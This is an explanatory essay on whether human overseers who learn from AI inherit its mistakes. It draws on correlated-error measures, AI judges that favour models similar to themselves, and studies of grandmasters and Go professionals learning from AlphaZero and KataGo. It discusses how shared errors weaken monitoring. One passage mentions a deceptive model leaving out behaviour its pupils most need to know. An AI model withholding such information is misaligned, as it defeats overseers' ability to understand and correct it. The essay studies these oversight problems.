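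Strigini and colleagues use invented figures to show that mixing easy and hard cases can inflate *L*. Their radiologist misses 24% of cancers overall, but 61% of those that the software fails to mark, so *L* is about 2.6. It is only 1.3 among the easy cancers and 1.5 among the difficult ones. Much of the overlap arises because she and the software both do badly on the difficult cancers. A study of whether learning from AI raises *L* therefore has to compare people on cases of similar difficulty, or it may attribute to shared training an overlap that comes from the difficulty of the cases.

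### What fewer false alarms are worth

Catch rate can't be the only measure of an overseer. Someone who answered the 10,000 questions by tossing a coin would catch half of the system's errors, more than the trained overseer does. But they would also raise 4,750 false alarms, and only 5% of their flags would be right.

The effect of a flag depends on what happens next. If the overseer's answer replaces the system's, the untrained overseer corrects 400 wrong answers but makes 1,900 right ones wrong. The trained overseer corrects 200 and spoils 200, which leaves 500 wrong answers, as many as the system produced without her. Neither should be able to overrule the system without further evidence.

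Suppose instead that each flag leads to a test that is always right, as a biopsy nearly is. The untrained overseer then leaves only 100 of the system's errors in place, while the trained one leaves 300. But the untrained overseer asks for 2,300 tests rather than 400. Her 1,900 extra tests prevent 200 extra errors, so she is the better choice if leaving an error in place is worse than doing 9.5 extra tests. That might well be true of a missed cancer, but it would not be true of a spelling mistake.

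A hospital may also be unable to do that many tests. If it can do only 400 and picks at random among the untrained overseer's flags, it will find about 70 of the system's errors. By testing everything the trained overseer flags, it would find 200. It would have to test 1,150 of the untrained overseer's flags to find as many.

When tests are plentiful, a fairer comparison might let the trained overseer flag more cases. If she picked another 1,900 at random, for 2,300 in total, she would catch about 59 more errors. That would bring her to 259, still well short of 400. She would do better by choosing the cases she felt unsure about, but if she learned the system's mistakes as facts, she may feel quite sure about them.

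According to premise 4, her new skill does not make up for her new blind spots. In this example, whether that is true depends largely on the cost of a test and the harm an error does. Training would be worthwhile for a hospital that can follow up few flags, but not for one where errors are very harmful and tests are plentiful.

### When wrong answers can differ

Yes-or-no questions make shared errors look worse than they often are. Suppose each of the 10,000 questions has five possible answers. The overseer and the system can now give different wrong answers, in which case she flags the system's answer even though her own is also wrong. She misses an error only when she gives the same wrong answer as the system.

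This helps the untrained overseer. If her wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong options, she will match the system's wrong answer in only about 25 of the 100 cases that they both get wrong, so her catch rate rises from 80% to 95%. How much it helps the trained overseer depends on why she errs in the 300 cases that she and the system both get wrong. If these are hard cases and her wrong answers are spread evenly, about 75 will match the system's, and she will catch about 425 errors. If she learned the wrong answers from the system, all 300 may match, and she will still catch only 200. The loss from training could therefore be much smaller or much larger than with yes-or-no questions.

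The break-even rule still works if we count a miss only when the overseer and the AI give the same wrong answer. Researchers who record only whether each answer was right will not know whether the wrong answers matched, so they cannot tell a radiologist who was confused by a hard image from one who learned the software's mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity between AI models that takes account of different wrong answers. They named it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. A model answering a multiple-choice question gives each option a probability. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that the models would pick the same option. The average over all questions is the observed agreement,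 *c*obs. The expected agreement, *c*exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Then

CAPA = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more often than unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum.

In the yes-or-no example, the untrained overseer agrees with the system on 77% of cases, exactly as their accuracies predict, so CAPA is 0. The trained overseer agrees with it on 96%, while their accuracies predict 90.5%, so CAPA is about 0.58. CAPA corrects for the fact that accurate judges agree more often, but it treats the two judges alike, so unlike *L* it doesn't directly give a catch rate.

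Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study AI judges. They had nine models decide, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to difficult questions were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this could have arisen because the similar models were also more accurate, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

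This bias seems likely to get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. All of these models are well behind the best current ones, and the study did not establish what causes the similarity. But the results suggest that checking a model with one from another company may offer less protection than expected.

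Another experiment by Goel and colleagues bears more directly on what a pupil learns from its teacher. They trained larger models on answers, some of them wrong, from smaller models that had already specialised in the task. They also trained copies of the larger models on the correct answers, to see what the larger models could have achieved. On test questions that the teacher got wrong but the copy got right, the pupil was right 72% of the time, so it had not simply absorbed its teacher's errors. The pupils also gained most on tasks where they had differed most from their teachers at the start. But these pupils were larger than their teachers, whereas an overseer who learns from an AI system is usually weaker than it, so she may be less likely to get right what her teacher got wrong.

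### If the model trained the reviewer

Human reviewers may seem to avoid this problem because they didn't learn the way models do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a careful version of this argument for software security. AI models now write code, defend it against attacks and search it for flaws. If a single family of models does all three, Ghanem argues, it will tend to overlook the same flaws it tends to write. The paper uses the same covariance formula, with one function for the chance that the builder creates a flaw and another for the chance that the reviewer misses it.

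People with similar training can make the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Ghanem argues that only the mistakes reviewers share with the model that built the software matter here, and that people and models learn by different processes, from different data and towards different objectives. Ghanem cites studies of images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The changes reliably fool machines, but influence people only under severe time pressure, and then much less. Similarly, attackers can disguise malware so that a classifier passes it, but the program still has to carry out its harmful actions, which a human analyst can examine.

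Even if the reviewer learned her trade from the model, most of the difference in how they process images remains. She still has human eyes and a human brain, and studying a model's verdicts won't make her vulnerable to changes in an image that she can hardly see. She should remain a good check on errors that come from the peculiar way a neural network processes its input.

The difference in data may disappear. If she learned what safe code looks like from code that the model wrote or approved, the model's insecure habits may look normal to her, like the unmarked tumours in the radiologist's training library. Whether their objectives differ depends on how she was tested. If her course marked her right whenever she agreed with the model, she was learning to reproduce its judgement, including its mistakes. Being marked against attacks that had worked would have given her some protection from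 this. So Ghanem's argument still holds for errors that a person couldn't easily learn, but not for errors that examples can teach. The malware analyst is safer than most if she learned to examine what a program does, but she too could learn from a model which kinds of behaviour to ignore.

Ghanem lists learning from a common teacher model as one way two models can come to share errors, and treats sharing as a matter of degree. It's reasonable to extend this to people. A reviewer who took one short course from the model and has ten years of other experience shares far fewer of its errors than someone who learned everything from it.

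Ghanem also warns that human reviewers become less independent with exposure to the machine, and recommends that they record their own judgement before they see its verdict. The paper predicts that reviewers' errors will overlap more with the machine's if they see the verdict first. But judging first, like hiding the software's marks from the radiologist, does little about mistakes that a reviewer absorbed beforehand.

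Ghanem's measure of overlap has an advantage over *L* for comparing reviewers taught by the model with equally skilled ones who learned elsewhere. It divides the share of the model's own flaws that a reviewer misses by the share she misses among flaws planted independently of the model. Both numbers count only misses, whereas the denominator of *L* combines misses with false alarms. A reviewer who misses 30% of the model's flaws and 10% of the planted ones scores 3, however often she objects to sound code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports no experiment, but it recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the builder or the reviewer is a model that has been updated. By the same reasoning, an organisation should measure it again after its human reviewers take a course from the model.

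## How chess concepts were taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that human players seemed to lack, and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters to study. Researchers have rarely taken ideas out of a machine and taught them to people at the top of their field. The study is good evidence that people can learn from a machine, but weak evidence about premise 3, that people take over some of the errors of a system they learn from.

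### Finding a concept nobody has named

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and leaves out everything irrelevant. They represent it as a direction in the network's internal activations. When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers. Layer 19, a late layer, produces a list *z* of 16,384 numbers, and a concept is a list *v* of 16,384 weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives *v* · *z*, which should be higher when the concept is more present. The method would miss any concept that the network doesn't store as a direction.

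For a familiar concept, researchers could collect positions with and without it and look for a *v* that separates the two groups. Nobody can label positions for a concept that no human has, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices instead. Before each move, AlphaZero searches many continuations and chooses one. The team assumed that there was a reason it preferred this line to the rejected ones, and that the reason shows up in its activations.

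Let *z*⁺(*t*) be the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻(*j*, *t*) the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branched off after *j* moves. The method looks for the *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*j*, *t*) for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *J*

where *T* is the length of the lines and *J* is the latest branching point. The inequalities require the chosen line to score at least as high as every rejected line at every step. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. If one activation is always higher in the chosen line, for example, a vector with a single non-zero weight will do. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequalities as written, so a working version has to exclude it, perhaps by requiring a minimum gap.)

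When a player chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

The researchers first tried the approach on concepts people already know. On positions held back for testing, the layer 19 vectors satisfied the inequalities 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes from a puzzle collection, and 76% for features the chess program Stockfish uses. Pushing AlphaZero's activations towards a strategic theme could also make it solve more of the collection's puzzles on that theme. The collection had its own answers, so this test did not rely on AlphaZero to determine what was correct.

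To find more advanced ideas, the researchers compared the finished AlphaZero with a version rated 75 points lower and kept positions where the two chose different moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the study, reports that 1,308 games gave 3,974 such positions.

### The two filters

Many of the resulting vectors were no use for teaching. Some described ideas that strong players already have, and others fitted only one position.

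The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For each vector, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities, which they called prototypes. They then picked a student, which was an earlier version of AlphaZero saved during training. It had to be the latest version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student on some of the prototypes by reducing

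Σ KL(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*))

where the sum runs over the training positions *x*, and *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to each move. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The student's mark was the share of unseen prototypes on which it chose the same move as its teacher.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps by self-play. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain came from something specific to the prototypes. Filtering by this teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, which Schut and colleagues attribute to requiring that the student start below 20% agreement.

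The second filter tested whether a concept was new to humans. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and as many from AlphaZero's own games. From each set they extracted basis vectors, a kind of vocabulary for describing activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept as a weighted sum of *k* vectors from one vocabulary or the other. The novelty score is

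(error with the human vocabulary) − (error with AlphaZero's vocabulary)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every thousand original candidates were left.

Neither filter removes AlphaZero's mistakes. Suppose AlphaZero consistently overrates a certain kind of attack. It will choose lines that lead to such attacks, so the optimisation may find a vector for them. A student network can learn to overrate them too, and it will score well because it is scored on agreement with AlphaZero. If human players don't make this mistake, the vector will also fit AlphaZero's games better than theirs and be counted as new knowledge.

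Schut and colleagues checked each puzzle by having AlphaZero play against itself from the position. They dropped the position if the results did not fit AlphaZero's original estimate, or if the predicted result changed along the lines they planned to show. These checks can catch an isolated error, but they are less likely to catch a mistake that AlphaZero makes for both sides.

They also removed positions whose solutions appear in an endgame tablebase, a database of the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. These positions were too trivial for the study, but the tablebase would have shown for certain whether AlphaZero was right about them.

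### A bishop, a pawn and a queen

In one of the puzzles, White must decide where to put a bishop early in the game. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square from which it helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moves it further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed, even though the detour seems to give Black a free move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. Players normally value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop together at six, so they would usually want an immediate return for such a trade. In AlphaZero's line, White benefits gradually by bringing out more pieces against the weakened king.

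After seeing the lines, the grandmaster called the move to g5 "clever" and explained how White could use the pawn on h6 as a target. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four new ones after it.

### The grandmasters' results

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won a world title of some kind. The preprint thanks them by name, but its results do not show which player is which.

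The grandmasters worked at home in three phases. In phase 1, they had two hours to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four on each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. In phase 2, they had one hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In phase 3, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. Counting the repeats in phase 2, each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. Puzzles were randomly assigned to phase 1 or phase 3.

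| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Each player was taught different concepts, 13 in all. Scores improved on eight of them, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the spread of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be well above zero with an error of 0.3.

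Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the sample is so small. With so few puzzles, the second set might have been easier for some players. They also raise the possibility of priming. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player may have learned only that the answer tends to be a strange-looking move, and may have searched for strange moves in phase 3 without understanding the concept. They think this is less likely with players who look for non-obvious ideas all the time. That is reasonable, but the study had no comparison group. If other grandmasters had spent the hour on equally surprising moves that illustrated different concepts, the study could have measured how much priming matters.

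### What counted as a correct answer

Schut and colleagues marked the players' answers against AlphaZero's solutions, and rejected even a matching move if the player's written comments gave incorrect reasoning. The results therefore show that the players' answers moved closer to AlphaZero's, which is evidence of better chess only to the extent that AlphaZero was right.

AlphaZero's moves were probably right most of the time, because it is much stronger than any human and the researchers had screened the puzzles. Even if it was wrong in 3 of the 51 puzzles in phase 3 and the players copied all three mistakes, they would still have found 21 good moves, compared with at most 13 before. I think the grandmasters very likely learned some good chess.

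For oversight, however, those three puzzles would matter most, and a player who avoided AlphaZero's mistake on one of them would have lost the point. We would expect higher scores whether players learned only AlphaZero's good ideas or its bad ones as well. The results are therefore not evidence for or against premise 3.

In phase 3, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The preprint suggests that they may have been overthinking, or falling back on strategies they knew better. That is a fair description if AlphaZero was right, but a player who considers a wrong move from AlphaZero and rejects it is doing what a good overseer should.

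Other disagreements came from puzzles with several good moves more than from mistakes on either side. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, while the grandmaster wanted to move the rook or the king to e1. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that this was a poor puzzle because many other moves were just as viable. They had not required AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the next best one, so a player could lose a point for a good answer.

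In another endgame, AlphaZero forced a draw by pushing a pawn to g4. The grandmaster agreed that the position was a draw but objected that other moves would also draw without risk and would give White a chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero learned by playing an equally strong opponent, and its training did not reward one drawing move over another. The grandmaster's knowledge of how to set problems for a fallible opponent belongs in H−M, the part that only humans have, and a player rewarded for matching AlphaZero might stop using it.

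To find out whether the players' chess improved, researchers would need a standard independent of AlphaZero. Endgame tablebases are the most reliable, but they cover only positions with few pieces, and many of AlphaZero's most interesting ideas arise earlier in the game. For those, researchers could use a strong engine with a different design and training history, although it might share some of AlphaZero's mistakes. They could also have several engines play out each position many times from both AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's, and compare the results. The players' tournament results would be the most natural measure, but so much else affects them that the effect of an hour of training would hardly show. Studies that grade Go players' moves with KataGo also need an independent standard.

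To test premise 3, researchers would need to find positions where AlphaZero's move is bad by an outside standard, then check whether players chose those moves more often after the training.

### Whether the players could check for themselves

In phase 2 the grandmasters could work out for themselves whether a plan succeeded, because they saw full lines of play, including AlphaZero's second and third choices near the start of each line. Players this strong had a good chance of finding any flaw in a plan. The objection to the pawn move in the drawn endgame shows that at least one of them read the lines critically.

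How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake. A grandmaster can check a forced sequence of captures almost as well as a machine can. But AlphaZero's lines often end with its own evaluation, such as "White is slightly better". In the bishop puzzle, a player can confirm that the sacrifice does not lose at once, but has to judge whether White's position many moves later is worth a queen. If AlphaZero misjudged such positions, its lines would look convincing but lead to the wrong conclusion.

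The lines also omitted replies that AlphaZero had barely explored, because the researchers trimmed its search to keep the material readable. A player would have to think of such a reply unprompted, with about four or five minutes for each puzzle. In another puzzle, a grandmaster had wanted to sacrifice a bishop, but AlphaZero preferred a quiet pawn move. After seeing its analysis, the player called the sacrifice "too emotional". According to the preprint, the sacrifice leads only to a draw, so the player may have recognised a better argument. But the player may also have deferred to a stronger opponent, and we can't tell which from the comment.

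Schut and colleagues suggest that future players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, which would let them test objections that its prepared lines don't cover. But the responses would still come from AlphaZero, so a sound objection might seem to fail if it depends on a reply that AlphaZero overlooks.

### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, a researcher on the AlphaZero study, has since worked on ways to learn concepts from language models. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for machine concepts, because a familiar word such as "good" suggests that the machine means what we mean by it. They add a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent that word.

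In one experiment, the language model Gemma wrote several answers to each request and rated them. Researchers then trained the new word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers, so that it came to mean an answer Gemma would rate highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. As with AlphaZero's student network, the test measured agreement with the machine. It involved no human learners, so it does not show whether a person could learn from the word which answers Gemma rates highly.

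Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked models what such words mean. They tested each explanation by putting it in the request in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers or flattery, the new words moved the model an average of 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the target, and its written explanations moved it 83% of the way.

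But an explanation can pass this test without meaning anything to a person. Gemma had learned a new word for single-sentence answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut another model's median answer, Gemini's, from 37 sentences to 4. An overseer who tested the explanation on a second model would find that it worked but still have no idea why. Counting sentences gives an outside standard for the length of an answer, but it doesn't measure what a person has understood. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) develops the method further as a way to control models, which does not require a human pupil either.

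### Predicting a machine and agreeing with it

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose "agentic interpretability", in which a model converses with its user, keeps track of what the user knows and is confused about, and uses this to help the user understand the model better. They imagine, for example, a chess tutor built on AlphaZero that finds out what a player already understands, sets puzzles slightly beyond that, and answers questions. They report no experiment on learners.

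They would judge whether a person has learned a machine's concept by the person's agreement with the machine. The test is how well the person predicts the machine's answers on new examples. They would fall back on an outside standard, such as whether a chess player's rating improves, only when nobody can look up the machine's answers.

This makes sense for their purpose, because someone who wants to understand a machine should be able to predict its mistakes as well as its successes. Predicting a mistake is also very different from making it. The radiologist, for example, knew which images the software read badly and sent them for an ultrasound.

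The grandmasters' scores can't separate skill at predicting AlphaZero's moves from skill at finding the best move, because the players had to say which move they would play themselves. Researchers could instead ask players both what AlphaZero would play in each position and what the best move is. A player who got better at predicting AlphaZero without naming its bad moves as best would have learned about the machine without adopting its errors.

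Kim and colleagues also warn that their approach relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could leave out the behaviour its pupils most needed to know about. They suggest that methods that inspect a model's internals directly may suit high-stakes uses better. They also imagine combining the two approaches, with researchers changing parts of the network during the conversation and checking its explanations against what they observe.

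### When the answer does not depend on the machine

Some fields already have a way to check answers without relying on the AI. Software can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had no established way of doing. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that, given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the best software tells which is which about 97% of the time, although it remains unclear which features it uses. Researchers have looked for features that people can measure, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a formula based on such features is right 78% of the time on the same task in young adults. None of this work taught doctors to tell sex from these photographs. But if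 someone did, patients' records would show which of the doctors' answers were right, including on photographs that the software gets wrong.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, taught people and measured agreement and success separately. Their 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network whose links were each worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links later. People rarely think of this strategy, but a learning program found it after practising on 1,000 networks.

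The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines. Each later player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. In the populations with only humans, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, some people used the strategy in every later generation, after the machines had gone. Depending on the generation, about 30% to 50% of players in these 15 populations could describe it in writing.

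The players who had learned from machines, directly or through other people, made more of the moves a machine would have made and also earned more points. The points depended on the rules of the game, not on the machine's evaluation of the moves, so this result is better evidence than the chess study provides that people can gain real skill from a machine.

The experiment still doesn't test premise 3, because the machine's strategy was the best one available and copying it could only help. Brinkmann and colleagues could adapt the design by using a machine that plays well on most networks but badly on one kind. People would probably still choose to learn from it, since they chose by average score. Their scores on that kind of network would then show whether they had also learned its mistake.

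## How Go and chess players changed after learning from stronger programs

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study spent an hour studying the program's solutions, whereas professional Go players have had years to learn from programs far stronger than they are. Nearly all of them now study this way, so Go can show how a whole community of experts changes when it learns from a few machines. Tournament rules forbid using programs during play, so apart from occasional cheating, the moves in professional games reflect what players have learned rather than help from a program during the game.

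AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but DeepMind did not release the program, so Go players could at first only study its games. In 2017, other developers released programs that were also stronger than any professional and that anyone could run at home.

### Better moves by KataGo's estimate

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seemed to have learned most from AI. In each position, KataGo chose a move of its own. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the professional had made. The quality of the professional's move is

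100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move)

If KataGo gives the player a 52% chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move and 49% after the professional's, the professional's move scores 97%. The researchers controlled for differences between players so that they wouldn't mistake a change in who was playing for a change in skill.

The quality of Go players' moves rose very little between 1950 and 2016, then climbed sharply. On average, an ordinary move in the AI era scored about 0.6 percentage points higher than one from before it. Writing as a competitive Go player, TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these data show only a minimal effect on human performance. The gain per move is small, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains could add up to a lead of 18 percentage points over an opponent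 who had not improved. That lead would help a person less than it would help KataGo, because people make so many mistakes later in the game.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020 to study what players needed in order to learn. On average, each move lost 3.5 points compared with a program's choice. Seeing AlphaGo's moves does not seem to have meaningfully improved their play. Players improved after October 2017, when open programs such as Leela Zero let them look up the estimated win rate of any move and the replies the program expected.

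The paper describes this as observing the program's reasoning, which is generous because players could see how the program rated each position but not why. The open programs also let players practise on any position as often as they liked, which may explain part of the difference.

### More than memorised moves

A player could raise her score by memorising the openings KataGo recommends, without getting better at judging other positions. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. About 40% of the moves in their data matched KataGo's choice, and when they removed these, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier game. It also rose in moves played just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, where a memorised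 sequence would have run out.

These tests do not fully rule out memorisation. A player may have memorised KataGo's second choice, or another program's first choice, and either would count as a different move. Even when the board as a whole is new, she may recognise a corner position she has studied. But memorisation is unlikely to explain all of an improvement that continues to move 50.

Players who have absorbed the program's way of judging can use it in positions they have never studied, and may repeat its mistakes there too, whereas players who had only memorised moves would repeat its mistakes only in the positions they memorised. Evidence that players learned more than memorised moves therefore makes premise 3, that people take over some of a system's errors, more plausible. It doesn't show that the premise is true, because the study measured the average quality of moves and didn't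 look separately at positions that KataGo gets wrong.

### The teacher as examiner

It could hardly have done so, because KataGo graded the moves. The study therefore has the same weakness as the one with the grandmasters, in that a player who makes the program's move gets full marks even if the move is a blunder.

Shin, Kim and Kim argue that a superhuman program provides an objective standard, because only a stronger player can judge human moves with authority. This is reasonable for most moves, since KataGo is usually right when it disagrees with a professional. But work on adversarial policies found flaws in KataGo, and players who adopted one of its mistakes would score higher by this standard while playing worse.

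Game results would be a standard independent of the programs, but they don't show whether players have improved as a group. Every game between two people has one winner, so the average win rate stays at one half even if everyone improves. Researchers can instead check whether players who made better moves by a program's estimate also won more. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) report that they did in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

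Even this check can miss mistakes that both players learned from the same program, which are the ones that matter most for oversight. Neither player may know how to punish such a mistake, in which case it won't affect the result. Researchers could look for these mistakes by using the strongest recent programs to identify moves that the programs of 2017 wrongly recommended, then checking whether professionals adopted them. This would expose any errors that later training had corrected.

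### New moves that everyone plays

Shin and colleagues found that players became more inventive after AI arrived, although copying a program might be expected to make them less so. In each game, the researchers looked for the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a higher score means that the players departed from earlier games sooner. The score should fall over the years as the database fills up, and it did until AI arrived, when it rose sharply. The rise remained after the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program playing itself and dated them just before the AI era, so that sequences copied from those games would not count as new.

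The new moves also became better. Before AI, they scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves at the same stage of the game, and afterwards only about 0.1 points lower. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI led players to explore and that exploring improved their play, although they say the causal link still needs testing. By their definition, however, a game has only one new move among the first 60. That move improved more than the others but contributes only about 3% of the improvement over those 60 moves, though leaving known paths may help in other ways.

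*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a community of professional Go players whose play has become much more uniform. The study covers 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and focuses on joseki, the standard patterns that players use in the corners early in a game. It defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For 15 years before programs became available, the four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of those played. Soon afterwards, that share reached 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never used rose to 18.7% by itself.

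Another of their measures takes every pattern into account. If *p* is the share of each pattern, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index is

Σ *p*²

and 1 divided by this index gives the number of equally common patterns that would be just as concentrated. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. It is as if players had gone from using 200 patterns equally often to using 20.

Players can depart from past play and become more alike at the same time. Suppose ten players each favour a different old corner pattern, and within a year all of them switch to one that a program recommends and nobody has played before. The pattern is new only in the first game that uses it, but Shin and colleagues compare the whole board, so later games can also count as new. For example, one player might begin the pattern on move 5 and another on move 9, after different moves elsewhere.

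*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers a much longer period and finds a smaller effect. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The year-to-year change in the mix of openings spiked in 2018 and soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared, whereas Japanese players had transformed the opening in the early twentieth century.

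| Study | Period | What it compares | Change after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 1950–2021 | Whole sequence of moves from the start | Players leave known sequences sooner |
| Choi and colleagues | 2003–2021 | Eight-move patterns in a corner | A few patterns dominate |
| Beheim | 1600–2024 | Mainly the first two moves | A brief spike in 2018 |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Players usually begin in the corners, and eight ways of playing the first two moves account for 90% of the games in Beheim's database. Learning from a program can change almost everything players do in a corner without changing where they place the first stone. Beheim also looked at the first seven moves and found that one popular family of openings had lost many of its variations in the AI era, which fits the loss of diversity in the corner patterns.

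His measure of yearly change can also make a permanent shift look temporary. If every professional had switched to the same new opening in 2018 and never changed again, the measure would have jumped in 2018 and fallen to zero in 2019.

Beheim's longer history shows that AI is not the only cause of sameness. The diversity of the first two moves reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and he links low diversity to a change from many small groups of players to a few large ones. Human teachers can have a similar effect. In 1996, the great player Go Seigen criticised a particular eighth move in one opening. The move had been getting more popular and had a respectable win record, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. Any comparison between players who learned from AI and players who didn't must account for the influential teachers the second group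 also had.

Beheim also points out that programs trained without human data arrived at many of the openings people already preferred. Players had little to adopt from the programs in those openings.

If the new corner patterns are better, players are right to adopt them, even if their games become more alike. *The dual edges of AI* reports that the new patterns give the two sides more equal chances, but a program made that assessment too. Before such programs existed, players found out which patterns were bad by playing them many times and seeing who did worse. Now they concentrate on a few patterns and seldom test the others, so if the programs underrate an old pattern, there may be too few games with it for anyone to notice.

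### Who changed most

Choi and colleagues' 2023 study covers 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, an average of 30 per game. Before programs became available, a professional's move gave a win rate 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move. Afterwards this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. Players improved mainly by making fewer errors that lowered their win rate by 10 points or more, and by making their worst mistake less severe.

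The gains were largest early in the game, when players face the most uncertainty. Early positions also recur from game to game, so what players learn at home is more likely to be useful. Younger professionals gained more than older ones. Players at every level improved, but the less skilled improved most.

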